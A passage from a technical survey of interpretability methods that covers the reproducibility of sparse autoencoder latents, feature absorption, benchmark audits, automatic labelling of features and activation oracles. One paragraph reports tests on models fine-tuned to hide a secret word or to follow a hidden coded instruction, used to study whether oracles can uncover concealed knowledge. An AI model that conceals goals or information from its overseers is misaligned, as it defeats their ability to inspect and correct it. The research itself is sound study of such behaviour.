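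Paulo and Belrose (2025) used this kind of test and found that two SAEs for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a more favourable result from 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

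The design of the dictionary also made a difference:

| Design | Active latents | FVE | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The L1 penalty makes strengths too small, but it also gives more repeatable latents. Massive activations provide one explanation. Suppose an activation has a component of 10 along the dominant direction, (1, 0). A dictionary can represent it with one latent along that direction at strength 10, or with two slanted latents, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), both at strength 10, whose second entries cancel. Both codes are exact, so a TopK SAE that allows 64 active latents favors neither. Infinitely many other slanted combinations also work, so training with different seeds can produce different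 ones. An L1 penalty favors the direct code because its strengths sum to 10, while those of the slanted code sum to 20.

The slanted latents can also look very important. Researchers often rank latents by setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's loss rises. In the example, removing one slanted latent leaves (5, −8.7), which adds a large error in a direction unrelated to the original signal. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries, 47 of the 50 most important latents by this measure had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When the researchers added a small L1 penalty to TopK training, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

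Their main remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. Across all the models with this problem, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the dictionary is already trained, one can instead exclude from the ranking any latents that partly point along the dominant direction, which removes at most 4% of latents. The two Gemma 2 models didn't need either remedy, since about 90% of their top latents already had a match.

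Dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, have often been seen as training failures, but opposite pairs of them may be a sensible way to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents for such a quantity. Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope that point in opposite directions along the dominant axis. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, the few latents that pointed almost exactly along the dominant direction reappeared in every run.

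### Subspaces that reproduce

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing randomly chosen unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing randomly chosen stable ones. This was true even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to account for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Their automatic labels contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. The word "phrase" was much more common in the labels of stable latents.

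Delisle and Tan also found that, across all latents, important ones were slightly more repeatable. Their finding that the most important latents in many models are the least repeatable seems to contradict this, but it concerns the very top of the ranking, and the slanted latents make up only about 1% of the dictionary.

Unstable latents are not necessarily noise either. For example, two dictionaries could cover the same plane using latents in different directions, one with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent every point in the plane with non-negative strengths. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match.

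Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of one SAE's unstable latents lay mostly in a subspace that fitted the unstable latents of other SAEs almost as well. But the subspace's effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions really use, was about 60% of the full space's, so agreement on it constrains the directions much less than agreement on a plane would. They also built artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 features that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

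If this explanation is right, the strength of a single unstable latent measures position along an arbitrary axis, and only the group's combined contribution is likely to mean the same thing in another dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to make latents more reliable. They pooled latents from several SAEs, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance, but the method requires several training runs.

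### Splitting and absorption

A latent that reappears in every run may still cover only part of its concept. In larger dictionaries, broad latents often split into narrower ones, so a single latent for mathematics might be replaced by separate ones for algebra and geometry. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single measure of mathematical content, but each narrow latent may still be accurate.

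Absorption is more misleading because a broad latent unexpectedly fails to activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "snake" along (0, 1), and its activation on the word "snake" is (3, 4).

| Code for "snake" | Active latents | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" 3, "snake" 4 | 2 | 7 |
| "snake" 5, with direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 |

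Both codes are exact, but the second is sparser because the "snake" latent has absorbed the information about the first letter. The "starts with S" latent still works for "sun" and "salt" but is zero on "snake", so a reader of the list would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "snake". The word always starts with S, so the combined latent is never wrong during training. Training favors the sparser code whatever the random seed, so an absorbed latent could easily pass the retraining test.

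To detect absorption, researchers need a concept whose correct answers they know, such as the first letter of a word. They look for words where the main latents for that letter don't fully register it and other latents compensate. Karvonen and colleagues measured absorption in dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It got worse with size in every design except Matryoshka, where it rose only slightly. Dictionaries with more active latents per token had less absorption, but they are harder to read. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents also grew with the number active.

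### Instability in whole sets of latents

Even if individual latents are reliable, the full list of active latents may not be. Bolik and colleagues found that adjectives can switch off some of a noun's latents, but this problem appeared only with real language models. In their earlier tests on artificial activations, when an SAE was wide enough, the latents active for two features together were close to the combined set of latents active for each feature alone.

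An adjective may change the activation of the noun that follows it, so the dictionary isn't always the cause when one of the noun's latents turns off. But some losses are unavoidable in TopK dictionaries because they keep the number of active latents at k. Whenever "yellow" adds a latent to "shovel", another must turn off.

Bolik and colleagues also measured how similar two words are by the overlap between their sets of active latents. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, this measure grouped words into human categories such as birds no better than the original activations did. Within a category, it barely correlated with people's judgements of which members are typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The sets were more useful for finding related texts. Among 30,000 snippets, one group with overlapping latents was largely about political summits and conferences.

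### Random baselines and untrained networks

A dictionary might also score well because the tests are easy. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, after replacing the weights with random numbers. These randomized models had learned nothing, but the labels for their latents scored about as well as those for the trained models' latents. This may be because text already has a lot of structure, which even a random network can pass on. But the latents in the random models usually responded to only one or a few tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers.

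The retraining test distinguishes a trained model from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the labels could still score highly. This is good evidence that a trained model's stable latents reflect something the model has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one baseline they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder weights. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or higher. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

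| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (FVE) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts in a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some new direction, so it can learn a good deal, and the baseline's encoder can learn freely. Trained SAEs may therefore still learn something useful, but the results show that a score of 0.90 for labels or 0.72 for concepts is weak evidence of good latents.

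### SAEBench and the reliability of benchmarks

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most developers of new SAEs reported little beyond reconstruction quality at a given sparsity. It combines eight measures. Besides loss recovered, absorption and the accuracy of automatic labels, it includes sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept such as sentiment. The other four measure what happens when researchers change or remove latents:

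- RAVEL tests whether one can change a single fact, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender, and tests whether removing the gender latents corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and tests whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.
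- Unlearning tests whether suppressing certain latents removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact.

Karvonen and colleagues applied these measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and found that gains in reconstruction did not reliably carry over to the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but with 40 to 200 active latents they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. No single number of active latents was best for everything, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. (Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of these tasks, which matters when choosing a method but not when comparing dictionaries.)

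Chanin (2026), who helped create the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The version of TPP that removes 50 latents had an average score of 0.094, but two single runs would have to differ by about 0.083 before one could trust the difference. Chanin also scored SAEs during training and found that SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on when the tests removed 500 latents, which, taken at face value, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

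The audit also used artificial activations with known features, so that Chanin could include a perfect dictionary. With ten latents removed, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality reasonably well, but almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on the easiest tasks when the probe could use 16 latents, so those scores couldn't separate good dictionaries from better ones. The most reliable measure was a newer form of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, but even it was less reliable for comparing similar designs. Across four variants of Matryoshka SAEs, only 7 of 34 scores showed differences clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of those measured reconstruction.

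Dictionaries for image models have similar problems. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a score based on automatic explanations.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The audit did not cover absorption, where Matryoshka SAEs had a large advantage, and it found RAVEL's overall score fairly repeatable. So there is still good evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but less evidence that it separates concepts better in general.

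## Labelling dictionary features in words

A newly trained dictionary has no labels describing what activates each latent. Writing them by hand is impractical for millions of latents, so researchers leave most of the work to a language model. They collect passages on which a latent is active, ask the model what the passages have in common, and then test whether the resulting label predicts where the latent is active in other text.

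### From examples to a label

The procedure comes from research on neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label and score all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source version for dictionary features.

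They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of mostly web text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed their activation strengths after each passage. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a label from these passages. One latent was active on phrases such as "will return to", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

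The choice of text limits what this procedure can label. A 32-token excerpt can't show that a latent depends on something several paragraphs earlier, and rare latents may not activate at all. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens, but only 1% failed to activate on text closer to the training data.

A stronger labelling model helps up to a point. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, according to OpenAI's summary of the neuron project. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as human ones, and that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much better. They estimated that labelling a million latents would cost $200. Scoring the labels costs considerably more.

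### Simulating strengths from a label

Bills and colleagues scored a label by testing whether a reader could use it to predict the neuron's values. Their method, called simulation, also works for the latents of a dictionary:

1. Choose some passages that were not used to write the label, usually a mix of passages with very strong activity and random ones.
2. Give a second language model the label and the passages, but not the true strengths.
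3. Have it predict a strength for every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

If p is a predicted strength, t is the true one, and p̄ and t̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

A score of 1 means the points (p, t) lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means p and t have no linear relationship.

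GPT-4's labels mostly scored poorly on this test. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, less than 1% of the total. Dictionary latents have since done much better than neurons on several measures, including in tests by Paulo and colleagues. In those tests, neurons still scored lower when only the most active ones on each token were counted.

The correlation can be high even when the predicted strengths are wrong. Suppose the true strengths on four tokens are 0, 2, 4 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 2 and 4. Every prediction is half the true value, so the points lie on a straight line and the correlation is 1. But if we used the predictions as reconstructions, the squared errors would add up to 21, compared with 35 for always guessing the average. The FVE would be 1 − 21/35 = 0.4.

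The simulator can also do fairly well by predicting only whether the latent is active. If the true strengths are 0, 0, 2 and 10 and the predictions are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the sum of products in the formula is 6, the two sums of squares are 1 and 68, and the correlation is 6/√68, or about 0.73. The label "camera equipment" might lead to these predictions, although it doesn't explain why one camera word gets a 10 and another a 2. Adding a thousand tokens on which both the prediction and the true strength are zero would raise the correlation to 0.83, because correct predictions of inactivity also raise the score.

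Another difficulty with using one language model to test a label for another is that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). In their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, simulation is still the most common automatic test, and eleven studies use it.

### Detection and fuzzing

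Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly distinguish inputs that activate a latent from inputs that don't. Latents are inactive on almost every token, so a predictor could capture most of the variance by predicting only whether the latent is active, then outputting its average active strength if so and zero if not.

Whether it does depends on how much the active strengths vary. For a rare latent, even a perfect yes-or-no prediction explains a share of the variance of about m²/(m² + s²), where m is the average strength when the latent is active and s is the standard deviation of those active strengths. With strengths of 2 and 10, m is 6 and s is 4, so the share is 36/52, or 0.69. If s is as large as m, it falls to a half. The argument is therefore good for latents whose active strengths are all similar, but weaker for those that range from faint to very strong. (How precisely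 the model itself needs a strength is a separate question.)

They proposed two tests on this basis that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of whole passages, and decides for each whether the latent is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked, and decides whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. Both tests are scored by accuracy. In the main experiments, each latent had 100 passages with activity and 100 without, so guessing would be right half the time.

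Detection and fuzzing reveal different errors in labels. Suppose a latent is active on the word "the", but only in legal documents. The label "the word 'the'" could do well on fuzzing, because correct marks would always be on "the". It would do badly on detection, because almost every English passage contains the word. The label "legal documents" would pick out the right passages in detection but do badly on fuzzing, because it gives no reason to prefer a mark on "the" to a mark on "court".

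With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents would cost about $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 with a shortcut that requires access to the model's token probabilities, and $18,700 without it. The two cheaper tests agreed with people about as well as simulation did, or better. Human raters judged 81 labels against passages on a four-point scale, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two other methods, including one that compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, had correlations of 0.32 and 0.34.

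Later results look similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and finds that language-specific latents generally have better labels. Labels with this accuracy are informative but would often mislead someone who relied on them to judge a single passage.

The choice of score can also affect which dictionary looks best. The innermost latents of a Matryoshka dictionary must reconstruct the activation without the other latents. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), they had an average simulation score of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the outermost latents, but Matryoshka dictionaries did slightly worse than others on fuzzing.

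None of these scores shows that a latent matters to the model's computation. In the earlier tests on networks with random weights, labels could accurately describe when a latent was active even though the network had learned nothing.

### Precision and recall on new inputs

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all use passages from existing text. Another approach is to start from the label and produce new inputs that it should cover. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* for 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 on simulation.

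For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. For the label "days of the week", the sentences would mention Monday, Tuesday and so on. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. This gives the precision, the share of inputs covered by the label that activate the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. This gives the recall, the share of inputs activating the neuron that the label covers.

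The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. About a third of the inputs that fit a neuron's label did not activate it, and half of the inputs that activated it did not fit the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 labels, higher simulation scores did not go with better precision and recall (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, so a relationship would be hard to detect.

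The recall test was strict because it counted any value above zero as active, while a score of 0.8 was only supposed to mean that a label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The low precision is harder to excuse, and Huang and colleagues explain how simulation could miss it. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 0.5. The simulation test used ten passages, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the label predicts their activity well. If one random passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label can get a perfect score in the other 99.5% of tests.

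Gao and colleagues recount a case like this that Bills and colleagues had themselves found. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every use of "stop" received a high score. Gao and colleagues expect this failure to become more serious as dictionaries grow, because the latents become rarer and more specific, so a random sample is even less likely to contain the inputs that would expose an overly broad label.

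Labels are hard to evaluate partly because ordinary language is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues ask whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" also predicts activity on question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", which leaves their scope unclear. A label about pizza and related food, for example, might or might not include mozzarella. Researchers have to decide such cases before calculating precision or recall, and they could reasonably disagree.

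### Running the model on predicted strengths

Precision and recall also don't distinguish a strength of 2 from a strength of 10. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues replaced the true strengths with strengths predicted from explanations, decoded them into an activation, and ran the rest of the language model from that activation. If the model's predictions remain good, the explanations have captured much of the information the later layers use.

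Predictions that are consistently too small are easy to correct in this test. If p is the predicted strength and t the true one, one multiplies every prediction for a latent by

average of (p × t) / average of p²

For the predictions 0, 1, 2 and 4 and the true strengths 0, 2, 4 and 8, this factor is 2 and the corrected strengths are exact. For the predictions 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the true strengths 0, 0, 2 and 10, the factor is 6. The corrected prediction is then 6 for both the true strength of 2 and the true strength of 10, so the correction does not recover which was stronger.

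Using a language model for all these predictions took too much computation, so Gao and colleagues tried the test with word patterns, such as a fixed phrase with one word left open. They explained every latent of a GPT-2 dictionary this way. In the best case, the model predicted text better than a statistical model that uses only the previous word, but it lost most of the performance it had kept with the latents' true activation strengths. Word patterns can express much less than English sentences, so the result is a poor guide to how well labels written in English would do. It does show that explanations can fall far short even when many of them look sensible individually.

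### Why labels from the strongest examples fail lower down

Many labelling methods give the language model only the passages where a latent is strongest. These are usually the clearest examples but the least typical. For example, a hypothetical latent might have a strength of about 9 on "lens", 5 on "aperture" and "shutter", and 2 on "photograph". If the twenty strongest passages all contain "lens", the obvious label is "lens". Someone who reads that label and sees a strength of 5 would conclude that the model was faintly representing a lens, when the text was about a shutter.

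Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the 40 passages: taking the strongest, sampling randomly from all active passages, or taking equal numbers from each tenth of the range from weakest to strongest. They then scored the labels on passages from every tenth. Labels based on the strongest passages had lower average scores on both detection and fuzzing than labels from the other two methods, which had very similar scores.

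The labels written from passages that strongly activated the latent were better at ruling out text on which it was inactive, because they were narrower, but they missed more of the text on which it was weakly active. All the labels became less accurate as activation weakened, and the accuracy of those from strong passages fell fastest. Scoring the labels only on strong passages, as is common, would have hidden this drop.

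Showing the model passages from the full range of strengths also has a drawback. Given "lens", "shutter" and "photograph", plus a few odd passages at a strength of 0.5, it may produce a label such as "nouns in descriptive writing", which fits every passage but is so broad that it has almost no predictive value. Paulo and colleagues saw labels of this kind, especially when the passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the range.

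Weak activations may sometimes have no good label. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of random activations in their dictionaries, especially the GPT-4 dictionary, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They also found that TopK dictionaries had fewer stray activations than those trained with an L1 penalty, since TopK sets many small values to zero. A drop in accuracy at low strengths can therefore come from a label that is too narrow or from a latent that has a clear meaning only when it is strongly active, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

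### What triggers a latent and what it causes

All of these labels describe the inputs on which a latent is active, and its effect on the model can be quite different from what they suggest. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might prepare the model to start the next word with a capital letter or help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would be right in both cases and score equally well.

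Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It is active in contexts where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts share no simple pattern, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. A label for its effect, such as "makes the model write about reputation", is shorter and more useful. A language model writes this kind of label by comparing text generated normally with text generated while researchers raise the latent's strength.

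These output-based labels need a different score. Paulo and colleagues let the model continue a set of prompts with and without the intervention. A second language model then estimates how probable the label is after reading each continuation:

S = average of [log p(label | text with the intervention) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

If the label has a probability of 0.02 after the changed text and 0.005 after the ordinary text, the score for that prompt is ln 4, or about 1.39. A label unrelated to the latent's effect should score about zero. A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent easy to describe, for example by making the model repeat only the word "reputation". Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that change the model's next-token predictions by the same average amount.

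In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores. Many latents that seemed meaningless when judged by their inputs had a recognisable effect on the output. Latents from the trained dictionary also scored higher than those from an untrained one, and real labels scored higher than randomly assigned labels.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons whose labels fit their inputs also affect what the model does. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of certain neurons with their values from the prompt "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 labels changed the answer about as rarely as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words did far better, but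 it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron was enough on any task. The result is partly specific to neurons, since a concept may be spread across many of them, and dictionary latents would not necessarily do as badly. Still, a good input-based score for a label is not evidence that the labelled unit has a causal role.

Feldhus and Kopf list only three studies that score feature labels by intervening on the model, and they report a growing demand in the field for more causal testing.

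### Choosing between two images

Researchers who study image models can show the examples themselves instead of a label. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained dictionaries on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using four image collections (two of birds, one of cars, and the general collection ImageNet). For each of the eight combinations of model and collection, they selected 1,000 latents and five pairs of images per latent. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can also read images, received an explanation of the latent and had to choose which image in each pair activated the latent more.

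The two pictures in each pair had to be more similar, in the image model's representation, than 99% of random pairs, and the latent's activity on one had to be less than 15% of its activity on the other. A vague explanation such as "a small brown bird" would therefore often fit both pictures.

The explanation was either a one-sentence label or a set of images. The label came from the images that activated the latent most strongly. The image sets contained those images with the active regions highlighted. In some tests, they also included the images that activated the latent least or redrawn versions of the strongly activating ones. To redraw an image, the researchers raised or lowered the latent's strength in the regions where it was active, and a separate network turned the altered activations back into an image. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

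| Explanation | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence label | 62.8% | 74.1% | 63.6% |
| Strongest images | 66.3% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Strongest and redrawn images | 68.2% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Strongest and weakest images | 73.0% | 76.9% | 71.7% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% | 72.7% |

The strongest images beat the label in all eight combinations, but usually by only a few points. Adding the weakest images helped more, since they show what the latent doesn't respond to. The redrawn images then improved seven of the eight results by up to 1.8 points. In one example, the strong and weak images suggested that a latent responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's position or to the bird being in flight. When the researchers raised the latent's strength, the tail turned bright white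 and the bird's pose stayed the same.

Redrawing is only partly reliable for finding out what a latent does. When Gu and colleagues fed the redrawn pictures back into the image model, the latent's activity moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

The main comparison is also a little unfair to words, because the label was written without the weak or redrawn images. In a smaller test with 200 latents, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote labels from the same evidence it was given in the image version. With only the strongest images, the labels scored 62.9% and the images 63.4%. With the weak and redrawn images added, the labels scored 67.1% and the images 72.9%. So contrasting examples improve a label, but a single sentence loses part of what the pictures show. A longer description might lose less. One image in each pair always has much less activity than the other, so even a perfect score would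 not show that an explanation can distinguish a strength of 8 from a strength of 10.

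## Describing a whole activation in words

A language model can also describe an entire activation without a dictionary. Before its first layer, the model converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Researchers can replace the embedding of one token with an activation recorded from a different text, since both vectors have the same number of entries. The model then generates text as usual.

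### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed that this can work without any training. They ran a model on one text, copied an activation from it, and inserted the activation into a second run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X". The insertion is

h̄ ← f(h)

where h is the copied activation and h̄ is the vector at the position of "X" in the second run. The function f can leave the activation unchanged or convert it, for example so that a different model can read it. The replacement can happen at any layer, and later layers compute from the new vector.

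One example used activations from the last word of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The resulting text was first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great, which suggests that the early layers had not yet combined the words into a name. On twelve tasks involving facts and common sense, the method did better than trained linear probes on six and about as well on five.

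It is less clear how much of the text comes from the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information. Those layers belong to a model with its own knowledge, so an activation that represents only France could lead to a sentence about Paris. But the second run's input doesn't include the original text, so any correct detail specific to that text must have come through the activation, unless it was correct by chance.

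Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a similar method with Llama 2 70B. They asked the model to summarise a message made of five placeholders, and replaced all five with the activation. To find out which words of the summary depended on the activation, they gave each word a score:

score = P(word | activation inserted) − P(word | placeholder left alone)

Both probabilities are conditional on the preceding words of the summary. In the summary "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" might have a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.05 without it, for a score of 0.55. "Attraction" might have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, for a score of only 0.02, because the words before it already make it likely.

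Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text-based games, where the model had to say which of two states an object was in. It was right about 60 to 80% of the time and did better on activations from later layers. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

### Training on questions and answers

A language model does not normally receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it may misinterpret one. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this by training a copy of the model to answer questions about activations.

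Nobody has a large collection of activations with correct descriptions, so Pan and colleagues create training data by controlling the target model's input. They have another language model write an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. They then run the target model with the instruction and record its activations. A copy of the target model receives these activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and is trained to give the prepared answer.

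The answers therefore come from the instruction, and the researchers assume that the activations contain the same information. When an activation lacks it, training still rewards the right answer, which teaches the copy to guess. The method is also limited to things researchers can set up in advance. Barez and colleagues list generalisation to other kinds of question as one of its main technical challenges.

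### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to make the method more general by training on more varied data. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about one or more activations. The prompt gives the layer they came from, then a placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v is added to the vector h at its placeholder:

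h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so if h is (6, 8), ‖h‖ is 10. The formula shrinks an activation of (0, 50) to (0, 10), then adds it to h to get (6, 18). An activation of (0, 500) would give the same result. This rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources, including differences between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues added the activation to h instead of replacing h because replacement made the vectors grow too large during training.

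Their training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The first was Pan and colleagues' set of questions about instructions. The second consisted of yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Including it improved most results when the total was held at 400,000 examples, and training on the full set gave the best results overall. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took only 10 hours on one H100 processor.

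Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the text. Some, for example, gave hints about a secret word but had been trained not to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best other interpretability method. For models that followed a hidden coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Starting a sentence like "The secret is..." in the user's turn and having the model finish it was also effective. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of three tasks.

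In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracles activations from a text that contained only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered questions about the person's favourite food or sport correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned. However, the fine-tuned models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, so their activations may not have represented the facts reliably.

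An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training does not teach it to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public Qwen3 oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong, and invent details when asked for specifics. Some of their successes come from text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tries to prevent this with training questions that the oracle can answer from the activation but not from the nearby text alone, though the improvements so far are modest.

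### The parts of a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to describe activations without choosing the questions or knowing the answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. The method uses three copies of a language model, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. One copy, the target model, supplies the activations and does not change. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor.

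The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces the embedding of one special token. The prompt asks for four or five short pieces of text about this activation. Before inserting the activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale it to a fixed length much larger than an ordinary embedding's. They suspect that this helps it pass through the early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers that can interpret it. Setting the length at about the 75th percentile of the original activations' lengths works well.

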